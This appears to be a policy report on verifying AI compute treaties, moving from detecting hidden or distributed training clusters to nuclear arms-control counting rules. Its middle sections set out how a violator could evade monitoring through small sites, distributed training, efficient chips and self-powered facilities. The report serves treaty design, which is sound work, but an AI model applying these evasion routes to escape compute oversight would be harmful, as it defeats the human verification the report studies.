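A developer needs about 2,100 H100s to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in four and a half months, but only about 390 to reach it in two years. A treaty that succeeded in slowing AI would give violators more time and so let them use a facility about a fifth of the size. But they would have to keep it secret for about five times as long, giving inspectors and informants more chances to discover it.

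### Better algorithms and better chips

Each time better algorithms force negotiators to lower the limit, the facilities that inspectors must find become smaller. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose that an ability now takes $10^{26}$ FLOP, so that 10,000 chips could produce it in 290 days. If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, 1,000 chips could do the same in the same time after

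$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

That is about two years if $g$ is 3, and seven months if it is 60. Somewhere between those two dates, the facility would change from one that satellites can usually find to one that resembles a hotel. Barnett expects limits on computation to eventually become unworkable if this continues, for example when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

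More efficient chips also make the same amount of computing power harder to see, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment rather than computation. Ten megawatts supports about 10,000 H100s. It would support about 14,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of the newest building at Google's Omaha site, and about 51,000 at the efficiency forecast for the next one. Those 51,000 could reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in 57 days. Tracking new chips would limit this problem, since a violator who could get only old chips would need a larger and hotter building for the same computing power.

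Once a dangerous model exists, searching for buildings does little to find copies of it, because running each copy takes few chips. Barnett warns that if such a model could do AI research by itself, a small hidden cluster could keep improving algorithms without a large training run.

### Searching the electricity grid

Parshall is more optimistic about detecting small sites. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, uses about as much electricity as 20 American homes once cooling is included. It also runs day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power after closing time. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least twice as much power as such a cluster, only six used it as steadily. Parshall concludes that a small cluster with its own electricity meter would almost always stand out.

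Electricity companies already find hidden consumers of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s. The provincial utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This method relies on a discrepancy between the two figures, which a cluster would not create if its owner paid for the electricity.

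To find clusters that the grid data would not reveal, inspectors would have to visit possible sites at random. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling training records. If 100 of 200,000 candidate sites hide clusters, inspectors would need about 6,000 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A larger training run needs more or bigger sites, so it is easier to catch. Parshall estimates that for a 95 percent chance of finding part of a hidden run within two years, American inspectors would have to make about 800 visits a year for a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, 6,700 for $10^{26}$ and 40,000 for $10^{25}$. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Random visits could therefore support a loose limit at a reasonable cost, but a strict limit would be hard to enforce this way.

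These estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right site always recognizes it. If inspectors missed half of the clusters they visited, they would need roughly twice as many visits. Even a 95 percent chance may not deter everyone. In the model Parshall uses, a rational violator goes ahead if the chance of discovery is below

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain}+\text{penalty}}.$$

If a state expected to gain 30 times as much from a secret model as it would lose if others found out, it would accept any risk of discovery below about 97 percent.

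The analysis also assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data, and it leaves aside sites that generate their own power. It therefore fits a government looking for a private group in its own country. If the government is the violator, its rivals would be relying on data from a grid it controls. Foreign inspectors could install their own meters, but only with that government's consent.

### Training spread over many sites

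The calculations so far have mostly treated the hidden facility as a single building. Distributed training divides the work among separate clusters that exchange results only occasionally, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough to link them. Each cluster can then be too small to attract attention or require registration.

Rahman reports that the largest published run using the main family of distributed training methods took $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is about half of the strictest proposed cap and a twentieth of the European threshold. Rahman also built a simulator to estimate what a determined developer could do, and concluded that distributed training could exceed every threshold in the laws and proposals examined, up to the highest at $10^{26}$ FLOP.

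Training this way would be inefficient, though. In the simulations, the hardware for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP costs under $2 million, but the hardware for $10^{26}$ FLOP costs $3.8 billion, over 2,000 times as much for 100 times the computation. The $10^{26}$ FLOP run would also produce a model only about as good as one that a normal data center could train with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. These figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments with much smaller models and at most 16 copies training together. Rahman thinks most of the assumptions are pessimistic about distributed training, but some, such as an unlimited supply of good training data, favor the violator.

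Researchers disagree about how much this threatens verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. The paper warns that if distributed training keeps improving, the largest runs could become less physically visible within a decade.

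Rahman and other researchers at MIRI reply that spreading out a project hides the buildings but makes the rest harder to hide. Because distributed training wastes computation, the violator needs more chips in total, and a good chip register would show more of them missing. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also proposes adding a memory limit to the draft treaty's registration rule, because each cluster normally must hold a whole copy of the model. MIRI estimates that this limit would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many sites.

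More sites also mean more people who might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it within two years is then 33 percent with ten people and 87 percent with 50. MIRI expects a violator to need tens of thousands of sites, which would make secrecy almost impossible. But Parshall's later estimates suggest that that many sites are needed only for runs near $10^{27}$ FLOP, and that hundreds might be enough for $10^{26}$. A small, loyal team might manage that. The people involved may also not know what the equipment is for.

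MIRI also proposes inspections of suspected sites, since evidence at one could lead inspectors to the others. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic and concludes that existing technical measures are not enough by themselves. Rahman thinks chip registers, informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make it possible to monitor distributed training. This is plausible if the registers are nearly complete from the start, but much less plausible while a million chips are unaccounted for.

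### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that these checks worked very well at declared sites. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities, and the standard safeguards did not detect them.

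Iraq came closest to building a bomb. It ran part of its secret program in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and outsiders learned how far the program had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

The negotiators had left this gap partly on purpose. According to the experts Baker cites, the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most states could not produce nuclear material entirely on their own. They also believed that states would never let inspectors go wherever they wanted. An AI treaty that concentrated on declared data centers would depend on similar assumptions, and falling computing requirements would gradually undermine the assumption that few states could cheat.

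After the Iraqi discovery, the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples, and negotiated Additional Protocols with individual states. These require states to declare more sites and let inspectors visit many other places at 24 hours' notice. As of 2023, Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while a protocol was in force. That is encouraging, but the protocols date only from the late 1990s, and the states most likely to cheat can refuse to sign one. Baker recommends giving AI inspectors flexible powers from the start, so they can close gaps without waiting for every state to ratify a new agreement.

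Even with the protocols, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look, and it is slow to reach conclusions. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement. AI inspectors would also lack one of the IAEA's best tools, which is testing for uranium particles. These can reveal past work, as they did at three suspected sites in Iran, but chips leave no such residue after they are moved.

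## Early warning from inputs and late confirmation from results

Chips leave no residue for inspectors to find afterwards, so a verifier needs to notice a violation while it is still going on. This is an argument for watching physical inputs, since a weak sign that comes early can be more useful than strong evidence that comes late. Rivals can see a data center under construction a year or more before the models that will run there exist, though it reveals little about them. Testing a finished model reveals much more, but by then the developer may have copied the model or put it to use.

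### How long each stage takes

A chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to begin mass production, according to TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). A government that spotted the foundations of a rival's factory would have three to five years before mass production began.

Large data centers are faster to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that they take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. The low end was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI reportedly built the much smaller Colossus 1 in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years.

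Low-resolution satellite images, available about every three days, clouds permitting, can show a rival when builders clear the land. Epoch AI assumes that installing the equipment takes another 150 days after the roof is on, so a rival who missed the earlier stages would still have about five months. Converted sites give less warning. GlobeSt reports that Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to frontier AI in early 2025. Analysts could not have learned of the change by looking for cleared land.

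Training takes months at most. Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, but Epoch AI, reasoning much as Rahman does, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Rahman's limit of four and a half months is shorter because it also accounts for growth in spending, which Epoch AI leaves out on the grounds that a developer can add new chips during a run.

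| Stage | Time it takes | What a rival could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 3 to 5 years to mass production | Negotiate, restrict sales of machinery, expand its own industry |
| Large data center | 1 to 3.6 years to one gigawatt | Protest, inspect the site, block deliveries of chips |
| Training run | Up to about 9 months | Demand an urgent inspection or a halt |
| Use inside the developer | Weeks or months, possibly indefinite | Demand tests, strengthen its own defenses |
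| Release | None | Test the model, defend against it, retaliate |

These times are upper limits, because a rival loses some of the time before it notices and more while it organizes a response. Suppose a data center takes 24 months to build, a rival notices it after four, and the two governments need six to agree on an inspection. Inspectors would arrive 14 months before the data center opened. If inspectors discovered a three-month training run after one month and needed two more to get access, the model would be finished when they arrived.

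The longer warnings also apply only to new capacity. A state that breaks an agreement by using chips it already owns skips the first two stages, so its rivals have at most the length of the training run as warning.

Cooperative checks also have delays. Harack and colleagues point out that a prover can commit to a record of its computations long before the verifier checks it. The verifier wants a short gap because a violation can continue until the check, but the prover may want a long one because holding the data back eases its security concerns.

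### False alarms and late alarms

A false alarm indicates a violation when the state is complying. A late alarm correctly indicates a violation, but only after the verifier's last chance to prevent the harm. Whether an alarm is late depends on how long the response takes. Three months may be enough to arrange an inspection but not to negotiate a new treaty.

Both errors are dangerous under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which rivals threaten sabotage to deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and activate sabotage plans, although China is only preparing a national cloud service. In a second hypothetical case, American spies miss a powerful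 new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Late alarms are especially likely for violations that involve using a model. Baker and colleagues warn that the effects of such violations may not be evident before they cause harm or give the violator an unfair advantage.

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change a verifier's mind. If $p$ is the probability of a violation before the sign appears, $v$ is how often the sign appears in violations and $w$ is how often it appears in innocent cases, the new probability is

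$$\frac{pv}{pv+(1-p)w}.$$

Suppose the starting probability is 5 percent. The upstream sign might be a large chip purchase, and the downstream sign might be a leaked test result that seems to come from a banned model. The rates are illustrative.

| Evidence | Appears in violations | Appears in innocent cases | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 5% |
| Upstream sign | 90% | 30% | 14% |
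| Downstream sign | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| Both, if independent | 72% | 0.6% | 86% |

In 1,000 cases, 50 of them violations, the upstream sign would appear in 45 of the violations and 285 of the innocent cases. The figure for the probability of a violation given both signs is too high if the signs have a common innocent cause, such as a secret but permitted military project. If 5 percent of the innocent states that bought chips also produced the downstream sign, that probability would be only 72 percent.

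The absence of the upstream sign would lower the probability of a violation from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for the absence of the downstream sign. But the first estimate holds only if violators cannot avoid the upstream sign. If half of them could avoid it by using small or scattered sites, its absence would lower the probability only to 3.6 percent.

### What each level of suspicion could justify

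A response is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above

$$\frac{c}{b+c},$$

where $c$ is the cost of responding to an innocent state and $b$ is the net benefit of responding to a guilty one. Suppose the benefit is 20 units if the alarm comes early and 5 if it comes late, when the developer has already copied the model.

| Response | Cost if the state is innocent | Probability needed, early alarm | Probability needed, late alarm |
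|---|---|---|---|
| Request an inspection | 2 | 9% | 29% |
| Impose sanctions | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Sabotage the data center | 200 | 91% | 98% |

The upstream sign alone, at 14 percent, would justify an early request for an inspection but not sanctions. The downstream sign alone, at 68 percent, would justify sanctions if it came early, but it usually comes late, when sanctions would require 80 percent. Even both signs together would not justify sabotage.

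The result changes if a state believes that its survival is at stake. If preventing a violation were worth 2,000 units instead of 20, sabotage would seem worthwhile even if the probability of a violation were only 9 percent, and the chip purchase alone would be enough to trigger it. Such a state would be dangerous if it had only upstream signs to go on.

Inspections reduce this danger by letting a verifier follow up an early, ambiguous sign with better evidence, but the two sides have to agree on how many to allow. In 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year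 did not ban underground tests.

### When everyone is building

Critics object that inputs give little early warning while everyone is building. TSMC was constructing 25 chip and packaging plants in 2026, about five times its usual number, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A very large new data center would have stood out a few years ago, but now it may only show that its owner is keeping up.

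In the example, if the upstream sign appeared in 80 percent of innocent cases instead of 30, it would raise the probability of a violation only from 5 percent to 5.6 percent. A verifier who protested every time the sign appeared would soon lose most of its credibility. Estimates of a site's capacity are also too rough to show that the capacity is slightly larger than the owner declared.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, takes the objection further (NIPP 2026). It argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and states are in an industrial competition over computing power, factories, talent and energy. If so, competing states would normally build more data centers whether or not they were planning anything forbidden.

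This objection describes 2026 well, when no treaty limits construction, but an agreement could make the warning sign rarer in innocent cases. If states had to declare every large data center, the sign would be an undeclared one. Some violators would instead hide forbidden work in a declared site, so suppose an undeclared site appeared in half of violations and 2 percent of innocent cases. Finding one would then raise the probability of a violation from 5 to 57 percent. Under a cap on construction, a new site above the cap would itself be a violation. The objection still applies to agreements that leave construction unrestricted, such as a ban on particular uses of AI.

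### Trading declarations for warning

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, proposes an agreement of this kind for training runs. The United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation. They could still develop whatever they liked, but an undeclared or unmonitored run above that amount would be a violation.

National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly run technical office would compare a narrow selection of these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on the consequences, such as more inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets.

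Suppose a developer declares a three-month training run one month before it starts, then uses the model internally for two months before releasing it. Its rival has six months' notice of the release, enough time to start repairing weak networks. The rival learns little from the notice about how capable the model will be, because training computation is only a loose guide to ability. Daley accepts this and describes the threshold as a "feasible warning indicator". Developers can also add abilities by letting a finished model compute for longer, which requires no new declaration.

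The bargain depends on neither side expecting a short lead to become permanent. If a lead will last only a few months, both sides may prefer to avoid surprises, since a surprised rival may start an expensive emergency program that the other then has to match. But if a short lead could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would lose too much by giving warning, though the trailing state would still welcome the warning.

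Even a small chance of a permanent lead could wreck the agreement. Suppose a state would gain 30 units by hiding a run but lose 50 from the response this provoked, so it would declare the run. If hiding the run also raised its chance of a permanent lead by 5 percentage points, and it valued such a lead at 1,000 units, its expected gain would rise to 80. That is more than the 50 it would lose, so it would hide the run.

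Daley also insists that detection be fast, because detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives the other side "information, not a warning". The agreement would therefore need checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. The checks could expose other secrets, so each side would have an incentive to limit them.

### Models that stay inside the company

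A developer can start using a model long before releasing it. *Under the Radar*, by the American advocacy group America First Policy Institute, estimates that in early 2026 AI companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

Governments and companies have since become more cautious about releases. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that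 employees of both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release at all.

Caution of this kind protects the public from a dangerous product but gives foreign governments less warning. They may learn about a model only through leaks and the results its developer chooses to publish, while the developer is already benefiting from it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, possibly without ever releasing them. A verifier who waited for release would never test a system that was only used internally.

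Even the developer's own government may not know about an unreleased model. An executive order of June 2026 invites American companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute argues that this leaves out models that a company plans to keep to itself. It wants companies to disclose any model, at any stage of development, that matches or exceeds their best model's score on a classified test, or at least to report their best internal capabilities regularly, perhaps monthly. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also favors more openness before release and wants independent experts to examine the developer's safety measures. A treaty could require similar reports to a joint office, but a state could omit a secret project.

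### When AI speeds up AI research

Internal models can also shorten the warning by helping to build their successors. According to the America First Policy Institute, Anthropic reported that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80 percent of it. Research has probably not sped up eightfold, because writing code is only part of the work. But if AI tripled the pace of research, a model kept secret for two months could be six months ahead, measured at today's pace.

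The same acceleration would reduce the value of upstream warnings. A data center might still take two years to build, but in that time a developer could use the chips it already had to do as much research as now takes six years. It could then use better algorithms to train a dangerous model before the new data center opened.

Hendrycks has suggested treating the use of thousands of AI systems for fully automated AI research as a red line. He expects such a project to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that such a project could move too quickly for that, and that waiting for automated research to begin means reacting as late as possible. The paper also predicts that AI's contribution to research will grow gradually, so rivals might be unable to identify the day a state crossed the line.

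MIRI would draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or when large numbers of them are gathered in data centers. Rivals could see a violation sooner and would have more time to stop it. The rule would also stop construction that nobody intended to use for a dangerous model, and MIRI acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

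## What arms control learned from counting launchers

An agreement that caps chips or data centers limits a proxy, something countable that stands in for the AI abilities governments worry about. Nuclear arms control has relied on proxies since 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other's warheads, but their satellites could count only launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. The two countries spent the next four decades looking for better ways to infer the number of warheads from the number of launchers.

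### SALT I and the freeze on launchers

The first agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it, prohibited both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. The United States had 1,054 at the time, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. The agreement also capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and a side could build up to its cap only by scrapping older launchers. The official US summary, reprinted with the text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), calls the agreement "essentially a holding action".

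The agreement did not provide for inspections. Each side would use its own satellites and other national technical means to verify compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's or to hide launchers deliberately. The agreement left out mobile missiles, which the United States wanted to ban because they would be hard to verify. It also did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

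Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology known as MIRV. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, regarded this as one of the improvements that SALT I allowed. "We have developed a MIRV but that is all that is taking place," he told Henry Kissinger, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

In June 1979 the United States declared 1,054 launchers on land and 656 on submarines, the same numbers as in 1972, according to data reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). But 1,046 of these 1,710 launchers were now for missiles with multiple warheads. The land-based missiles alone carried about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, roughly two per silo.

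The Soviet figures come from an official's archive that Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, made public. Multiplying the number of missiles of each type by the warheads they carried gives these approximate totals for land-based missiles:

| | 1976 | 1978 | 1984 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 1,416 | 1,416 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Separately aimed warheads | 2,480 | 3,580 | 6,010 | 6,300 |
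| Warheads per missile | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Between 1976 and 1984, the number of missiles fell by 1 percent while the number of warheads grew 2.4-fold. The 1984 force included 278 missiles with ten warheads each and 100 that stood in their silos with none, and SALT I would have counted them all the same way.

Total arsenals followed the same pattern. American strategic warheads rose from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 in January 1981, and Soviet ones from 2,500 to 7,000, according to Pentagon figures in a document published by the Federation of American Scientists. SALT I stopped the construction of silos, and the arsenals might have grown even faster without it. But it limited launchers, and the number of launchers became a poorer measure each year of how much damage either side could do.

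Podvig writes that American intelligence knew the number of Soviet missiles well but had much more trouble assessing what they could do. Some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, more than twice the real number. Analysts also expected a new generation of Soviet missiles to typically land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets, but Soviet planners, working from their own flight tests, put the figure at 350 to 400 meters.

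These errors mattered because American officials used the estimates to calculate how many of their own silos would survive a surprise attack. Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union in 1991 was barely as capable of destroying silos as American intelligence had believed it was ten years earlier. Meanwhile, fear of a "window of vulnerability" had helped to justify new American missiles. Accurate launcher counts did not prevent this, because the dispute was about what each launcher could do.

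### SALT II and the type rules

SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from January 1981. The Soviet Union declared 2,504, so it would have had to remove 254 to meet the lower limit. Up to 820 of the total could be launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The United States never ratified the treaty, because President Carter asked the Senate to delay it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, but President Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986.

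Satellites could not show how many warheads were on a missile in its silo, so the negotiators made assumptions. Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), if a missile type had flown once with two or more separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. Every launcher of a type that had held or fired such a missile counted as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles. This would overstate some forces, but a state could not escape the limit by claiming that a particular silo held a missile with one warhead.

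The rule depended on flight tests, which are hard to hide. The missile flies thousands of kilometers in the open and radios back measurements that the other side can intercept. Both sides agreed not to encrypt these signals if doing so would impede verification.

SALT II also limited how many warheads a missile could carry, which SALT I had failed to do. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than that type had already carried in flight. The limit was ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, and seven for the American Minuteman III. The United States had deployed the Minuteman III with no more than three warheads and promised not to exceed that number.

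In an exchange recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), Senator John Glenn doubted that tests would reveal a missile's full load. He imagined a missile built to carry 50 or 75 small warheads that released only four or five during its test. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance replied that using an untested system would be a huge risk. The treaty also addressed part of the problem by limiting the number of release maneuvers a missile could make during a test, whether or not each maneuver released a warhead.

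A government report that the committee published with the hearing described three kinds of monitoring: counting weapons, measuring qualities such as the weight a missile could carry, and watching for banned activities. It said that some cheating might go unnoticed, but concluded that the United States would discover cheating in time to respond if it was large enough to change the balance. American monitors would call a slightly less than 50 percent chance of detection "low confidence", but the report said that a Soviet planner would probably see it as a high risk.

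### Look-alike silos and bombers

The type rules caused trouble where one kind of launcher could hold two kinds of missile. The worst case was at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile fields with 180 launchers between them. All 180 looked like launchers for the SS-19, which carried six warheads. But some held the older SS-11, and American intelligence did not know how many, according to Iklé's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1976). The fields had 1,080 warheads if every silo held an SS-19, but could hit only 180 separate targets if every silo held an SS-11.

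Soviet negotiators said that most of the launchers at the two fields held SS-11s and asked for special treatment, but SALT II counted every launcher there as a multiple-warhead launcher. This would have used up 180 of the 820 such launchers that the Soviet Union could have on land. If the negotiators were telling the truth, more than half of those 180 held missiles that did not belong in that category. The treaty also required that, in future, launchers for the two kinds of missile look different from the outside.

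The treaty banned another look-alike, the intercontinental SS-16. It shared parts with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. According to the official American account reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States would have found it very difficult to tell the two apart once the Soviet Union had deployed them. The Soviet Union therefore agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16.

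Negotiators also tightened the rule on silo size, which limits the size of the missile inside. SALT I had allowed a silo's dimensions to increase by 10 to 15 percent. A government could read this as permission to increase both the diameter and the depth by 15 percent, which would increase the volume by 52 percent. SALT II limited the increase in volume to 32 percent, which is the increase produced by widening the diameter alone by 15 percent.

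For bombers, the treaty required what it called functionally related observable differences. An aircraft that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber was exempt only if satellites could see a feature showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had six months after the treaty took effect to add such a feature to 31 tankers that shared a basic design with one of its bombers. Glenn had asked how anyone could know which bombers carried long-range cruise missiles when they looked like all the others. The treaty dealt with this by counting every bomber of a type equipped for such missiles unless it was visibly different.

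### START I and assigned warheads

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, was the first of these agreements to limit warheads. Each side could have 6,000 on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The limit applied to "attributed" warheads, which were counted using a number the treaty assigned to each type of missile. For example, the treaty limited each side to 154 heavy missiles with 1,540 warheads, or ten per missile. Inspectors could visit bases and check that no missile carried more warheads than the number assigned to its type.

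The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists also has a rule for new missiles that a state might test with a suspiciously small load. If $T$ is the total weight a missile can deliver and $w$ is the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, most new types would count as carrying at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{0.4\,T}{w} \right\rfloor$$

warheads, where the brackets mean rounding down. A new missile able to deliver 4,000 kilograms and tested with a single 300-kilogram warhead would count as carrying five. The rule calculates a minimum from physical capacity, so it works even if the owner never shows what the missile could carry.

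A government could lower the warhead count assigned to some existing missiles by removing warheads, but it could subtract no more than 1,250 in total. Missiles of the same type with different numbers of warheads could not share a land base, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. If the government removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

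The treaty deliberately undercounted the warheads on bombers. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet one as eight, up to a set number of aircraft. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it held. The usual justification is that bombers take hours to arrive and can turn back, so they are less useful for a surprise attack.

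Suppose a state has 100 missiles of a type with an assigned number of ten, but 20 of them carry a single large warhead, as 30 Soviet SS-18s did in 1990. It also has 40 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each, the most that SALT II would have allowed on existing types, and 60 bombers with 16 bombs each. Under the American bomber rule, the state's force would count as follows:

| Part of the force | Warheads counted by START I | Real warheads |
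|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles | 1,000 | 820 |
| 40 bombers with cruise missiles | 400 | 800 |
| 60 bombers with bombs | 60 | 960 |
| Total | 1,460 | 2,580 |

START I would have overstated this force's missile warheads by 180 and understated its bomber warheads by 1,300. SALT I would have counted the same force as 100 launchers and ignored the bombers. START I's total was a poor estimate of the real arsenal, but both sides could calculate it in advance and neither could secretly change it. It was also a true upper limit on missile warheads, provided that inspections worked.

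### New START and real warheads

A short treaty signed in Moscow in 2002 required the United States and Russia each to reduce their strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia had wanted definitions and counting rules like those in START I, but the treaty contained none and had no inspections of its own.

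New START, which replaced it in February 2011, restored inspections and used them to count more precisely. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a combined total of 800 launchers and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires* (2026). Under the text reproduced by Aspenia Online (2010), each missile counts as the number of warheads actually on it. Officials at a base told visiting inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted the objects on top of it, which could be covered to hide their design. If one missile in five carried extra warheads, ten such checks would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one.

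The new rule rewarded states for removing warheads. The United States reduced all its land-based missiles to one warhead each, according to the PIR Center (2021), a Russian research institute. But New START still counted every bomber as one warhead, so the force in the example would have counted as only 920 warheads, with 820 on missiles and 100 for the bombers.

Counting deployed warheads also leaves out how many more each missile could carry. Under New START, a hundred Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each count as 100 warheads. The same missiles would carry 300 with three warheads each, the number the United States once deployed, and 700 with seven each, the number it tested. A government that kept the removed warheads in storage could therefore deploy more warheads without building any new missiles.

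The more precise count also depended on access, which the two sides lost in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. After that, each side could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but its inspectors could not count the warheads on a missile in person. The loss of inspections would have affected START I's assigned numbers less, because they depended mainly on the type of missile.

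New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but the United States did not formally respond (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief U.S. negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could if the two countries began to compete. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, fears that without shared information, each side will plan for the worst.

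The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes this as the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic weapons. The lack of a legally binding cap is less unusual than that suggests, because SALT I expired after five years and SALT II never took effect. For much of the Cold War, the US and Soviet governments kept to launcher limits through political promises alone, partly because each could check the other's launchers by satellite. An informal promise about warheads is harder to trust because satellites cannot check it.

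### What a cluster of chips would count as

In an AI treaty, chips would correspond to launchers, and the capability a developer can get from each chip would correspond to the warheads on each launcher. Capability per chip changes much faster than warheads per missile did. Warheads per Soviet land-based missile grew by about 12 percent a year between 1976 and 1984, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability may be falling by a factor of somewhere between 2 and 50 a year.

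Each of the four nuclear treaties suggests a way to count a cluster of 10,000 H100s:

| Counting rule | What the cluster would count as | Nuclear parallel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 H100-equivalents | SALT I | Ignores better algorithms |
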